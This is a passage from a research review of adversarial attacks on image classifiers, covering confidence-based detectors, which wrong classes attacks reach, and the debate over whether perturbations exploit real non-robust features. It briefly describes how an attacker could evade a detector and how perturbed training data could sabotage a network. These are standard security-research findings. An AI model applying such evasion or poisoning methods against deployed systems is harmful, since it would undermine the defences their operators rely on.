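At the usual budget of 8/255, the attacked picture has higher confidence than the clean one about 98% of the time, so a filter that rejects low-confidence pictures would mostly throw out clean ones and keep attacked ones. Rejecting pictures with suspiciously high confidence would catch many of these attacks. But an attacker who knew about this filter could stop the attack earlier, or split the probability between two wrong classes as Ozbulak and colleagues did.

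The same worry applies to the other scores in the table, because this attacker ignored them. Kalita and Singh tested four of the networks at 8/255 against an attacker that also tried to keep the output stable under the mild edits. When the attacker put a lot of weight on stability, the stability score became useless, but only 9% of attacks changed the label. They conclude that an attacker using this method can rarely both fool the network and keep its output stable. Their results with a smaller weight seem less reassuring for anyone relying on the score, because 86% of attacks changed the label and the score ranked a clean picture above an attacked one only 67% of the time.

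*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 networks trained on attacked pictures with networks of the same designs that had standard training. Under PGD attacks, the standard CIFAR-10 networks were more confident on average when they were wrong than when they were right. The networks trained on attacked pictures were less confident overall, and their confidence helped to separate PGD errors from correct predictions.

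This advantage mostly disappeared with Square Attack, the black-box method in AutoAttack, where the confidence of standard networks was almost as useful. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that the specially trained networks had adapted to the gradient-based attacks used in their training. Part of the result may also be due to Square Attack stopping, as they describe it, once the label flips. It would then tend to leave pictures near the boundary, where any network's confidence is low.

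A more elaborate filter uses a second network to check the first. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a "verifier" on pictures designed to fool both networks. The verifier rejects a picture if it gives too little probability to the label the first network chose. They set the threshold to reject about 5% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures, then gave attackers full knowledge of both networks. The verifier accepted 57% of the targeted attacks at 8/255 that had fooled the first network. Its training included only L∞ attacks, and it accepted 96% when the attacker instead had a Euclidean budget of 3.0, six times the usual one.

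## How often is the wrong class an implausible one?

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and a picture from each can be given any of nine wrong labels, so there are 90 kinds of error. Robust accuracy treats them all alike, even though mistaking a truck for a frog is less plausible than mistaking it for an automobile. To measure how often attacks produce implausible errors, researchers have to decide which wrong labels are implausible for each true class and then count those errors over many pictures.

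### Four measures of implausibility

Words give a rough guide to how similar two classes are. WordNet, a database of English words, arranges nouns in a hierarchy, with "dog" below "mammal" and "mammal" below "animal". Mopuri and colleagues judged attacks by the Wu-Palmer similarity, which depends on how far down the hierarchy two words still share a category:

similarity = 2 × (depth of the lowest shared category) / (depth of one word + depth of the other)

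The table below applies this formula to a simplified hierarchy for CIFAR-10. "Object" is at depth 1, and "animal" and "vehicle" are at depth 2. "Mammal", "bird", "frog", "road vehicle", "airplane" and "ship" are at depth 3, and the individual mammals and road vehicles are at depth 4. WordNet has many more levels, so using it would give different values.

| Pair | Lowest shared category | Similarity |
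|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | Mammal | 0.75 |
| Automobile and truck | Road vehicle | 0.75 |
| Airplane and ship | Vehicle | 0.67 |
| Deer and bird | Animal | 0.57 |
| Bird and airplane | Object | 0.33 |
| Frog and truck | Object | 0.29 |

Mopuri and colleagues gave an attack credit for a new label only if its similarity to the old one was below 0.7. By the values in the table, an attack would get credit for changing a label from airplane to ship, but not from cat to dog.

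The hierarchy reflects what words mean, not what things look like, so by this measure calling a bird an airplane is almost as absurd as calling a frog a truck. But birds and airplanes both have wings and often appear against the sky. In a 32×32-pixel picture, a distant bird may be a dark smudge that a person could easily mistake for an airplane.

A simpler measure counts an error as implausible if it turns an animal into a vehicle or a vehicle into an animal. Anyone can apply this rule to a published table of errors, but it makes mistakes in both directions. It counts every confusion of a bird with an airplane as implausible, and it counts a horse labelled "frog" as plausible, although no person would confuse the two.

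Human mistakes are the most direct evidence of what people find confusing. CIFAR-10H is a public dataset with labels from about 50 people for each picture in the CIFAR-10 test set. If five of them called a particular bird an airplane, then a network that does the same has made an understandable error. "Airplane" would be implausible for a close-up of a parrot that all 50 recognised as a bird. These labels can therefore separate confusing birds from obvious ones, which the word hierarchy and the animal-vehicle divide can't do. However, 50 answers can't distinguish an error that one person in a thousand would make from one that nobody would make, and a careless click looks the same as real confusion.

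The last measure is the network's own ranking of the classes before the attack. If a network gives "bird" a probability of 90% and "airplane" 8% for a picture of a bird, an attack that changes the answer to "airplane" has only swapped the top two classes. The ranking helps predict what an attack will do, but it comes from the network being studied, and a network that relied on strange features might rank second a class that looks absurd to people.

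Mopuri and colleagues also derived a measure of visual similarity from the network's last layer. That layer has one vector of weights for each class, and they treated two classes as similar if their vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. The results matched closely across four networks trained on ImageNet, which makes the measure less dependent on the choice of network, though all four could still differ from people's judgments.

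The word hierarchy and the animal-vehicle divide always count "airplane" as an implausible label for a bird, whereas with human labels or the runner-up class, the answer depends on the picture. Most of the CIFAR-10 figures below use the divide because researchers can apply it without collecting new data. These figures may overstate the number of absurd errors if they include birds that really do look like airplanes.

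### The rate expected by chance

Suppose an attack spread its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes. Six of the nine wrong classes for a vehicle are animals, so 67% of the errors on vehicles would cross the divide. For an animal, four of the nine are vehicles, so the figure would be 44%. The test set contains 4,000 vehicles and 6,000 animals, which gives an overall rate of

0.4 × 6/9 + 0.6 × 4/9 ≈ 53%

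More than half of all errors would therefore be implausible even if the attack had no preference for implausible classes.

This calculation assumes that the attack succeeds equally often on every class, but it doesn't. Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, attacked a network with PGD and found that it still correctly labelled 71.6% of automobiles but only 25.3% of cats. Images of animals accounted for about 72% of its errors. Allowing for this lowers the chance rate only slightly, to 51%, so about half is still a reasonable baseline.

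### Networks trained to resist attacks

Several studies have counted the wrong classes predicted by networks trained to resist attacks. A common method is adversarial training, in which the network learns from pictures that an attack alters anew at each step. Schwinn and colleagues ran an untargeted attack at 8/255 on each of 19 networks trained by various methods, then averaged the resulting tables of true and predicted classes.

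A few pairs of classes, such as cat and dog or automobile and truck, accounted for much of the total. Airplane and ship, deer and frog, and deer and bird were also common pairs. The classes in these pairs look less alike but tend to have similar backgrounds. Errors within a pair were about equally common in both directions. Schwinn and colleagues don't list bird and airplane as a pair, although both often appear against the sky.

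Different networks also tended to fail on the same pictures. When Schwinn and colleagues left out the two weakest networks, the other 17 all mislabelled 2,471 of the 10,000 test pictures under attack, and all correctly labelled another 3,319. This would be very unlikely if each network had its own unrelated weaknesses. Some of the shared errors aren't clearly wrong. Under attack, all the networks labelled a golf cart and an ambulance as trucks, although the dataset labels both as automobiles. They also all labelled a picture of a ship in the air as an airplane.

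In *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021) trained two ResNet-18 networks, one with standard training and one with adversarial training, and attacked both with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. For every pair of classes, they calculated the share of pictures from one class that the network assigned to the other. With adversarial training, untargeted attacks often made the network mistake one animal for another, but the rates of vehicle-to-animal errors, including truck to frog, fell to almost zero.

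Low rates for individual pairs can still add up to a noticeable share of all errors. Tian and colleagues give complete counts for the 1,000 cat images in the test set, using a network trained with a variant of adversarial training and attacked with a strengthened form of PGD.

| Predicted class | Unaltered cats | Attacked cats |
|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | 710 | 262 |
| Dog | 88 | 254 |
| Frog | 64 | 139 |
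| Deer | 38 | 113 |
| Bird | 43 | 82 |
| Horse | 15 | 53 |
| Airplane | 18 | 34 |
| Truck | 14 | 33 |
| Automobile | 4 | 16 |
| Ship | 6 | 14 |

Of the 738 errors on attacked cats, 97 (13%) went to the four vehicle classes, with no more than 34 in any one of them. If errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, 44% would go to vehicles, so attacked cats were classified as vehicles far less often than expected by chance.

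Without any attack, about the same share of the network's errors were of this kind (42 of 290, or 14%). The share that went to "dog" was also similar, at 30% without the attack and 34% with it. The attack increased the number of errors two and a half times but hardly changed the mix of wrong classes. For this network and this class, the attack seems mainly to have produced more of the mistakes the network already tended to make.

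In the same study, Tian and colleagues tested what happens when the obvious wrong class isn't available. An attack had made the network label 200 cats as dogs. The researchers removed all the dogs from the training data, retrained the network and repeated the attack, and 119 of the 200 cats kept their correct label. An attack that could easily reach any wrong class would have moved nearly all of them to another one, such as "deer" or "truck". For more than half of these cats, "dog" was apparently the only wrong class the attack could reach.

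### The effect of the background

Attacks may make classifiers confuse deer with birds because their pictures share backgrounds, but the shared backgrounds could also be a coincidence. Tian and colleagues tested this idea by adding coloured backgrounds to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, so that some digits shared a colour. They then trained a network on these pictures with adversarial training. Under attack, the network confused digits that shared a background colour, even though the colour has nothing to do with a digit's shape. The backgrounds had a much smaller effect on its errors with unattacked pictures.

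They also replaced the background of all 1,000 cats with plain white, because the cats that the network labelled most reliably under attack already had white backgrounds. The number of attacked cats labelled correctly rose from 262 to 403, and the number labelled as dogs fell from 254 to 136. But the number labelled as vehicles rose from 97 to 155, and vehicles' share of the errors doubled from 13% to 26%. For unattacked cats, that share also roughly doubled, from 14% to 27%.

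With white backgrounds, the network therefore made fewer errors, but a larger share of them were implausible. This is probably because the original backgrounds, such as carpets or grass, helped the network identify the picture as an animal. If so, some of the plausible errors happen because people photograph cats and dogs in similar places, not because the network has learned how similar the two animals are. By the same reasoning, a network would easily mistake a bird in a clear sky for an airplane, though none of these experiments tests that pair on its own.

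### Networks with standard training

These results may not hold for networks with standard training, because adversarial training changes which features a network uses. Bai and colleagues also included a standard network and found a much clearer separation between animals and vehicles in the adversarially trained one. However, they show the standard network's rates as a coloured grid and don't state what share of its errors are between animals and vehicles, so we can't compare that share directly with the 53% expected by chance.

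The evidence that untargeted attacks on ordinary networks also favour similar classes is less direct. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, Hou, Han and Li (2023) used 20 steps of PGD to attack a CIFAR-10 network they call "vanilla-trained". More than 40% of the dogs were classified as cats, and more than 40% of the cats as dogs. Errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes would have put at most about 11% of the pictures in each. It isn't clear whether "vanilla-trained" means standard training or the ordinary form of adversarial training.

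Their explanation should apply to both kinds. An untargeted attack weights each wrong class by its current probability, and Hou and colleagues connect those probabilities to how similarly the network represents the classes. The last hidden layer turns a picture into a vector, and each class has its own weight vector. The logit of a class is large when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. Hou and colleagues found that the weight vectors of different classes had similar magnitudes, so the logit depended mostly on the angle between the two vectors.

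Suppose each class's weight list has length 1 and a dog's list of numbers has length 10. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8 for "dog", 0.5 for "cat" and −0.1 for "truck", then the three logits are 8, 5 and −1. "Cat" is e⁶, or about 400, times as probable as "truck", so the attack's first step gives the cat logit about 400 times as much weight as the truck logit. If the step makes "cat" more likely, its weight usually grows further. The untargeted attack therefore behaves almost like one targeted at "cat".

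This argument explains why the wrong class tends to be one that the network treats as similar to the right one. People may not find the two classes similar, though, and the argument doesn't explain which classes the network assigned to the other dog images in the experiment.

### What one pixel can do

One-pixel attacks on ordinary networks don't use gradients, so the argument about weighted logits doesn't apply to them in the same way. Su and colleagues generated 400 candidate changes, each with a position and a colour. They then combined candidates at random and kept the better ones, for up to 100 rounds.

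*Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) later tested similar attacks on the same three network designs. The table gives both studies' success rates. "Any" means any wrong class counted as a success, and "chosen" is the average success rate over attempts to reach a particular wrong class.

| Network design | Su, Kaggle pictures, any | Su, original pictures, any | Su, original pictures, chosen | Wang, original pictures, any | Wang, original pictures, chosen |
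|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 68.7% | 22.6% | 3.6% | 12.8% | 2.9% |
| Network in Network | 72.9% | 35.2% | 4.9% | 21.0% | 5.9% |
| VGG-16 | 63.5% | 31.4% | 6.0% | 43.4% | 22.8% |

The rates vary a lot even between networks of the same design. VGG-16 was the hardest of the three to fool in Su's experiment on the noisier Kaggle pictures, but it was by far the easiest in Wang's. Training details and search settings differed between the studies, so the rates shouldn't be treated as properties of the designs.

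The pattern of wrong classes was more stable. Su and colleagues found that one pixel could turn a cat into a dog much more easily than into an automobile. Cats and dogs were again a vulnerable pair on the original test pictures. Most pairs were about equally vulnerable in both directions, but ships became airplanes very often and the reverse was rare. The wrong class was generally similar to the true one, and the dog that one pixel could move to all nine other classes was a rare exception.

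Wang and colleagues also restricted the changed pixel to either the object or its background. On VGG-16, changing one pixel on the object changed the label of 41.6% of pictures. Changing one in the background did so for 18.2%, which is surprisingly high given that the object itself stays the same. For some pictures, the two attacks led to different wrong classes.

Three-pixel attacks on VGG-16 provide a minimum for how often implausible targets succeed. Wang and colleagues changed three of the 1,024 pixels in each of 500 pictures, trying to move each picture to all nine wrong classes. About 3,066 of these 4,500 attempts succeeded, or 68.1%. If the pictures had the usual mix of 300 animals and 200 vehicles, 300 × 5 + 200 × 3 = 2,100 attempts were from one animal to another or one vehicle to another, and the other 2,400 were between animals and vehicles. Even if all 2,100 succeeded, the remaining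 966 or so successes must have been between animals and vehicles, which is at least 40% of those 2,400 attempts.

This minimum applies only to attacks with a chosen target. It doesn't show how often an untargeted attack would end in an implausible class, because an attacker who accepts any wrong label can stop at "dog" without trying "truck".

### ImageNet

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so it allows many more wrong answers than CIFAR-10, but it also has many more similar classes. About 130 of its classes are dogs or other canines. An attack can fool a network just by getting it to name the wrong breed, a mistake many people would also make.

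Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, studied errors that transfer between networks. They selected 19,025 pictures that seven networks all labelled correctly and attacked them with a chosen target class, using either PGD or Carlini and Wagner's method. They then tested the altered pictures on networks that had not been used to make them. They counted any label that was neither the true class nor the target as an untargeted success. Their final collection contained 289,244 such examples.

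In 71.1% of cases, the wrong label was among the second network's top five classes for the original picture. One of those five is the correct class, so random errors would fall on the other four of the 999 wrong classes only 0.4% of the time. When Ozbulak and colleagues considered only the top three classes, the figure was still 59.6%.

They also counted how often the wrong class was in the same group of animals as the correct one. The last column of the table shows what that rate would be if errors were spread evenly over all 999 wrong classes.

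| Group | Number of classes | Wrong label stayed in the group | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All organisms | 410 | 90.0% | 40.9% |
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Hoofed mammals | 17 | 44.3% | 1.6% |

The figure for canines partly reflects how many breeds the dataset contains. The figure for all organisms is closer to a test of the animal-vehicle divide. Only 10% of the errors classified a living thing as something else, compared with 59% by chance. Ozbulak and colleagues found that errors on man-made objects were less likely to stay within the same group. They suggest that many supposedly successful attacks on ImageNet produce plausible mistakes, and that researchers should report the wrong classes along with the success rate.

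Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about attacks on CIFAR-10. Ozbulak and colleagues wanted many examples that transferred, so they used a PGD budget of 38/255, almost five times the usual 8/255. Also, the attack targeted a particular class on one network, and the label from the second network was a side effect. The attack's effect on the network it was designed for may be quite different.

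The type of attack also matters a lot. Mopuri and colleagues ran several attacks on 10,000 ImageNet pictures and recorded how far the original label fell in the network's ranking. DeepFool never pushed it below third place. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rises as the original label falls further, DeepFool scored 0.02 on all four networks, while PGD, which doesn't stop at the boundary, scored between 0.68 and 0.83.

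A high score doesn't necessarily mean that the new label is implausible. A network might label a dog as a similar breed while ranking its true breed 200th. In one of their examples, several attacks on the same picture of a mixing bowl produced widely different labels. DeepFool's was "eggnog", a drink that usually appears in a bowl or a cup, while others included "wool" and "viaduct". Mopuri and colleagues found that visually similar labels were less common with universal perturbations, which are single patterns designed to fool a network on many pictures. Such a pattern can't adapt to the network's second choice for each picture, which may be why its errors look more arbitrary.

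### Which errors need a target

An untargeted attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier can readily make it mistake a cat for a dog, an automobile for a truck, or an airplane for a ship. It may also make the classifier mistake a bird for an airplane, especially if the bird is small and the sky fills most of the picture. But untargeted attacks on adversarially trained networks almost never make them mistake a truck for a frog. Bai and colleagues report that even when the attacker chooses the target class, errors between animals and vehicles are harder to cause than errors within either group.

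On networks with standard training, an attacker can usually get an implausible label, such as "frog" for a truck, by targeting it. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, the hardest of the nine wrong classes required, on average, a perturbation only about one and a half times as large as a random one did, still well within the usual limit. An untargeted attack on a truck may produce "automobile" because that class is slightly closer or starts with a higher probability, even though the attack could also reach "frog".

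The two-class networks give the same impression. If a network separates only frogs from trucks, its only possible wrong answer is an implausible one. A simple gradient attack could still fool such a network on most pictures, but only with larger changes than the usual budget allows.

An untargeted attack may also miss a class only because it never tried it. Schwinn and colleagues found this with one adversarially trained network, where an attack using a standard loss never changed the label of an automobile or a truck. Their own loss adds random noise to the network's outputs at each step, which made the attack explore directions that looked unpromising at first. With this loss, the attack reached many more combinations of true and wrong classes, and robust accuracy fell from 51.3% to 47.9%.

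Untargeted attacks therefore do not usually produce errors like the truck labelled "frog", but a targeted attack can produce them in a network with standard training.

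## Does the network rely on real patterns that people cannot see?

When a network labels a truck "frog", the error alone doesn't show whether the perturbation is meaningless noise or a real sign of a frog that is too faint for people to notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that perturbations can contain real signs of the wrong class. They trained a network on pictures that nearly all looked mislabelled, and it still learned to recognise ordinary photographs. Other researchers have reproduced the result but disagree about what it proves.

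### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. It could measure how furry the picture looks, or compute a weighted sum of its 3,072 colour values, with weights that mean nothing to a person. They rescale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the dataset. For simplicity, they use two classes, with the label y equal to +1 for one (say, frogs) and −1 for the other (trucks).

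A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Here E[…] is the average over pictures of the kind in the dataset. A feature is robust if it remains useful when an attacker alters each picture, within the set Δ of permitted perturbations, to make the feature as misleading as possible:

E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

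A useful feature is non-robust if this second average falls below zero.

Suppose one feature has an average y · f(x) of 0.6, and the attacker can lower it by 0.2, to 0.4. The feature is robust because its average stays positive. Another feature has an average of 0.5, but the attacker can lower it by 1.1, to −0.6. The second feature predicts the class of ordinary photographs almost as well as the first, but under attack it favors the wrong class. A weighted sum over the whole picture can easily behave like this because thousands of tiny changes add up.

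Standard training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features, so Ilyas and colleagues conclude that networks will learn to rely on useful non-robust ones unless something in the training discourages it.

These definitions let a feature count as useful and non-robust even when its non-robust part is unrelated to the class. For example, one can start with a robust feature, such as the rough outline of a frog, and add a large multiple of some pattern that hardly ever occurs in photographs. The sum is useful because of the outline and non-robust because an attacker can insert the pattern, which has nothing to do with frogs. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition vacuous because one can build a non-robust partner like this for every robust feature. The case for non-robust features therefore depends on the experiments.

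### Training on the wrong labels

The main experiment has six steps:

1. Train a network (a ResNet-50) on CIFAR-10 in the standard way.
2. Choose a target class for each training picture.
3. Alter the picture with 100 steps of targeted PGD, within a Euclidean budget of 0.5, so that the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Replace the picture's label with the target class.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these altered and relabelled pictures only.
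6. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered test pictures with their true labels.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the target classes in two ways. In the random version, each of the ten classes was equally likely, so about a tenth of the pictures labelled "frog" showed frogs, another tenth showed trucks, and so on. The visible object therefore did not help predict the label. About 48% of the pictures showed a vehicle labelled as an animal or an animal labelled as a vehicle.

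In the shifted version, every class took the label of the next class in alphabetical order, so airplanes became "automobile" and automobiles became "bird". Trucks, the last class, became "airplane".

The table gives the new network's accuracy on ordinary test pictures. Restricted ImageNet is a part of ImageNet that Ilyas and colleagues sorted into nine broad classes of animals.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
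|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 figure for shifted labels is the lowest in the table but also the most surprising. Every training picture labelled "bird" showed an automobile, and every picture of a bird was labelled "cat". Someone who learned the ten words from these pictures would call automobiles birds and birds cats, and would get every ordinary test picture wrong. The network got 43.7% right, far more than it would have by guessing. The only thing in its training data that could have connected birds with the label "bird" was the perturbation added to the automobiles.

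The network also learned something from the visible objects. It gave 16.2% of test pictures the shifted label, for example by calling an automobile "bird". Ilyas and colleagues made another shifted dataset, using an adversarially trained network to compute the perturbations. A new network trained on that dataset gave the shifted label to 65.5% of test pictures and the true label to only 5.8%. The visible objects and the labels were the same in both datasets, so the perturbations must explain the difference.

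Two further checks make a fluke unlikely. On CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later, the networks trained on random and shifted labels scored 55% and 44%, respectively. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the whole experiment and got 62.0% and 33.4% on the original test set.

These results don't directly settle the case of the truck and the frog, though. Only two of the ten shifts, automobile to bird and horse to ship, cross between animals and vehicles. Ilyas and colleagues report a single accuracy for all ten classes, and the other eight shifts could account for all of it. The network may have learned a lot about cats from altered birds but little about birds from altered automobiles.

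Nakkiran points out that the experiment implies a way to sabotage training. Suppose someone perturbs each training picture toward the next class but keeps its correct label. Pictures of birds would contain the pattern for "cat", and a network trained on them should learn to connect that pattern with the label "bird". It would then tend to label ordinary cats "bird", even though every training label was correct.

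### A dataset with mostly robust features

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They started with an adversarially trained network, which they assumed used mainly robust features. For each training picture, say of a truck, they picked another at random, say of a dog. They changed the dog picture's pixels over 1,000 steps until the network's last hidden layer produced nearly the same numbers for both pictures, then labelled the result "truck". They didn't limit the size of the changes, and the result looks somewhat like a truck. Because they chose the dog picture at random, whatever remains of it doesn't help predict the label.

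As a control, they did the same with a standard network. Each resulting picture still looks mostly like its starting picture, so a person would see, for example, a dog labelled "truck". The table shows how networks trained on each dataset performed on the ordinary test set.

| Training data and method | Unaltered pictures | Attacked, L2 budget 0.25 | Attacked, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, standard training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
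| Original pictures, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| "Robust" pictures, standard training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| "Non-robust" pictures, standard training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network in the third row was trained without any attacked pictures, yet it withstood far more attacks than an ordinary network. Changing only the training data therefore made a network more robust, at least against these attacks. But this network was much less robust than the adversarially trained network whose features the researchers had tried to copy.

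### Could the new network be learning something else?

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with replies from its authors. Two of the comments propose other reasons why a network could learn from wrongly labelled pictures.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations contained faint traces of robust features. The reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) explains how this could happen. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and an attack can change it by only 0.1. With random labels, half the pictures labelled "cat" show dogs, so the feature's average for that label is 0. The attack moves each of these pictures 0.1 toward "cat", which raises the average to 0.1. A network could learn the feature from this small difference and later use it to recognize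 ordinary cats, for which the feature is +1.

To measure the effect, Goh trained a linear classifier on only ten simple features that he could prove were robust. Trained with the random labels, it scored 23.5% on the ordinary test set, well above chance. The original paper's total for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, so robust features explain a larger part of the result than Goh's comparison suggests. He compares 23.5% with 88%, which is the original paper's figure for Restricted ImageNet. The 23.5% is also a minimum, because more complex robust features might have given a higher score.

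This explanation doesn't work for the shifted labels. If all dogs have the label "cat", the feature has an average of −1 for that label before the attack and −0.9 after it. The average is still negative, so a network that relied on the feature would label ordinary cats wrongly. Goh's classifier scored only 6.81% with shifted labels, which is worse than guessing. He concluded that non-robust features could plausibly account for most of the accuracy of networks trained on the shifted labels.

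Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the new network was recovering what the first network had learned. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He then had it label the training pictures and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered pictures with their wrong labels scored 49.7% on the test set. Wallace describes this as a kind of distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. In his view, the relabelling experiment is a special case of learning from a network's errors, which doesn't require perturbations.

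Engstrom and colleagues largely accept the description but say that it supports their claim. If the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it may label a horse on grass "frog". A second network trained on this error can learn the same association, which is a useful feature because it helps classify ordinary photographs. They add that the second network can have a different design from the first, so it can't simply be copying the weights.

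This seems a good answer to the main point. In Wallace's experiment, the labels come from the trained network, so they can carry information about it. But Ilyas and colleagues chose their labels at random or by a fixed rule, so the information must have come through the perturbations. That information also improved the new network's accuracy on test pictures that neither network had been trained on, which would be hard to explain if it concerned only the first network's quirks. Wallace's results do show, though, that successful learning from wrong labels doesn't prove that the useful pattern is invisible, because the pattern in his unaltered pictures could be something people easily see, such as green grass.

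### Adversarial examples that barely transfer

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. If non-robust features are real patterns in photographs, that would explain why, because networks trained on similar photographs would learn many of the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea by training networks of five designs on the shifted dataset, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that reached higher accuracy on ordinary test pictures. Ilyas and colleagues had predicted this result, although five designs are not many.

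Nakkiran looked for adversarial examples that would not transfer. He trained a ResNet-18 to attack, called f here, and ten more networks of the same design from different random starting weights. Each step of his attack lowers the sum of two losses:

L(f, x, target class) + average of L(fᵢ, x, true class) over the ten other networks fᵢ

The first term pushes f toward the target class, while the second keeps the other ten networks predicting the true class. If the attack adds a real sign of a frog to a truck, the other networks should respond to it and the second loss should rise. The attack therefore favours changes that affect only f.

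He then tested whether a newly trained network also classified the pictures as the target class, and he repeated the shifted-label experiment with them. The L∞ budget was 8/255, and the Euclidean budget was 2.5, five times the usual size.

| Attack | Fools f | Transfers to a new network | Trained on these pictures: true labels | Trained on these pictures: shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
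| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His attack fooled the network it targeted almost as often as PGD did, but the images it produced hardly ever fooled other networks. A new network trained on these images learned nothing useful about the true classes. It learned to recognise the visible objects by their shifted labels, calling automobiles "bird" and birds "cat", so its accuracy on the true labels was below the 10% expected from guessing.

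Some adversarial examples are therefore what Nakkiran calls bugs, meaning oddities of one trained network that don't correspond to any pattern in the data. He could make one for almost every picture within the usual limit on how much a picture may be changed. He thinks the search method determines which kind of adversarial example an attacker finds.

Nakkiran also built a dataset that he says contains no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Each picture is all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the pictures have the wrong label. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a linear rule can tell the two classes apart even if every pixel value moves by 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it reproduced 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of just 0.01 could then flip its answer for almost every test picture.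 The network had been robust after one pass through the data, so the weakness seems to have come from memorising the wrong labels.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing the bugs in networks won't get rid of them all. They also took Nakkiran's result as support for the link between transfer and features, because a new network trained on the examples that failed to transfer learned nothing about the true classes.

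"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" also suggests that networks may prefer non-robust features, but Nakkiran's table supports this claim less well. In the paper's own experiment, the network followed the perturbations more than the visible objects (43.7% against 16.2%). When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with ordinary PGD at 8/255, the visible objects had more influence (40.4% against 23.7%). The network still learned from the perturbations, since 23.7% is well above chance, but its preference seems to depend on the attack and the perturbation budget.

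*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, says the sceptics in this exchange failed to refute the original argument and ended up extending it. That is fair for the basic experiment, but it leaves out how far Nakkiran narrowed the conclusion.

### How many ordinary attacks use features?

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common each kind of adversarial example is. For each network they attacked, they trained four more of the same design with different random starting weights. They then measured how much the average output of these four networks differed between the original picture and the altered one. If the attack made the original network label a truck as a frog, they divided this difference by the typical difference in output between ordinary trucks and ordinary frogs. A score near 1 means that the alteration changes the other networks'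 output about as much as replacing the truck with a real frog would. A score near 0 means that the alteration hardly changes their output, which suggests a bug.

The table shows results for two CIFAR-10 networks under targeted PGD. One was trained in the standard way and the other with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method for finding weights that still give a low loss when changed slightly.

| Budget | Standard: robust accuracy | Standard: successful attacks scoring below 0.1 | Sharpness-aware: robust accuracy | Sharpness-aware: successful attacks scoring below 0.1 |
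|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Most successful attacks on the standard network were bugs by this measure when the budget was tiny, but almost none were at the usual 8/255. Crawford and colleagues infer that bugs often need smaller changes than features do, but that gradient-based attacks tend to exploit features when the budget is large enough.

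Sharpness-aware minimisation removed many of the bugs, but the network was just as vulnerable as the standard one to perturbations of 5/255 and 8/255. This fits the argument that an attacker can still exploit features after training has removed the bugs.

The two kinds of adversarial example also differ in stability. Crawford and colleagues made one set with ordinary PGD and another with Nakkiran's method, both with a perturbation limit of 16/255, then randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the pictures. The PGD examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time, while the network went back to the true label for 85.7% of the examples made with Nakkiran's method. A pattern that survives such edits looks more like something the network learned from many photographs than an accident of exact pixel values.

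However, the score may exaggerate how much the attacks use real features. A score above 0.1 requires only a moderate change in the other networks' outputs, and they may not predict "frog". In Nakkiran's test at 8/255, only about half of the PGD examples made a new network predict the target class. Since all the networks in Crawford's comparison have the same design and training data, they might share a weakness that has little to do with what frogs look like.

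Even so, these results make it unlikely that a typical targeted attack at 8/255 on a standard network works through pure noise. When such an attack gets a truck labelled "frog", the perturbation probably contains something that other networks also use to identify frogs.

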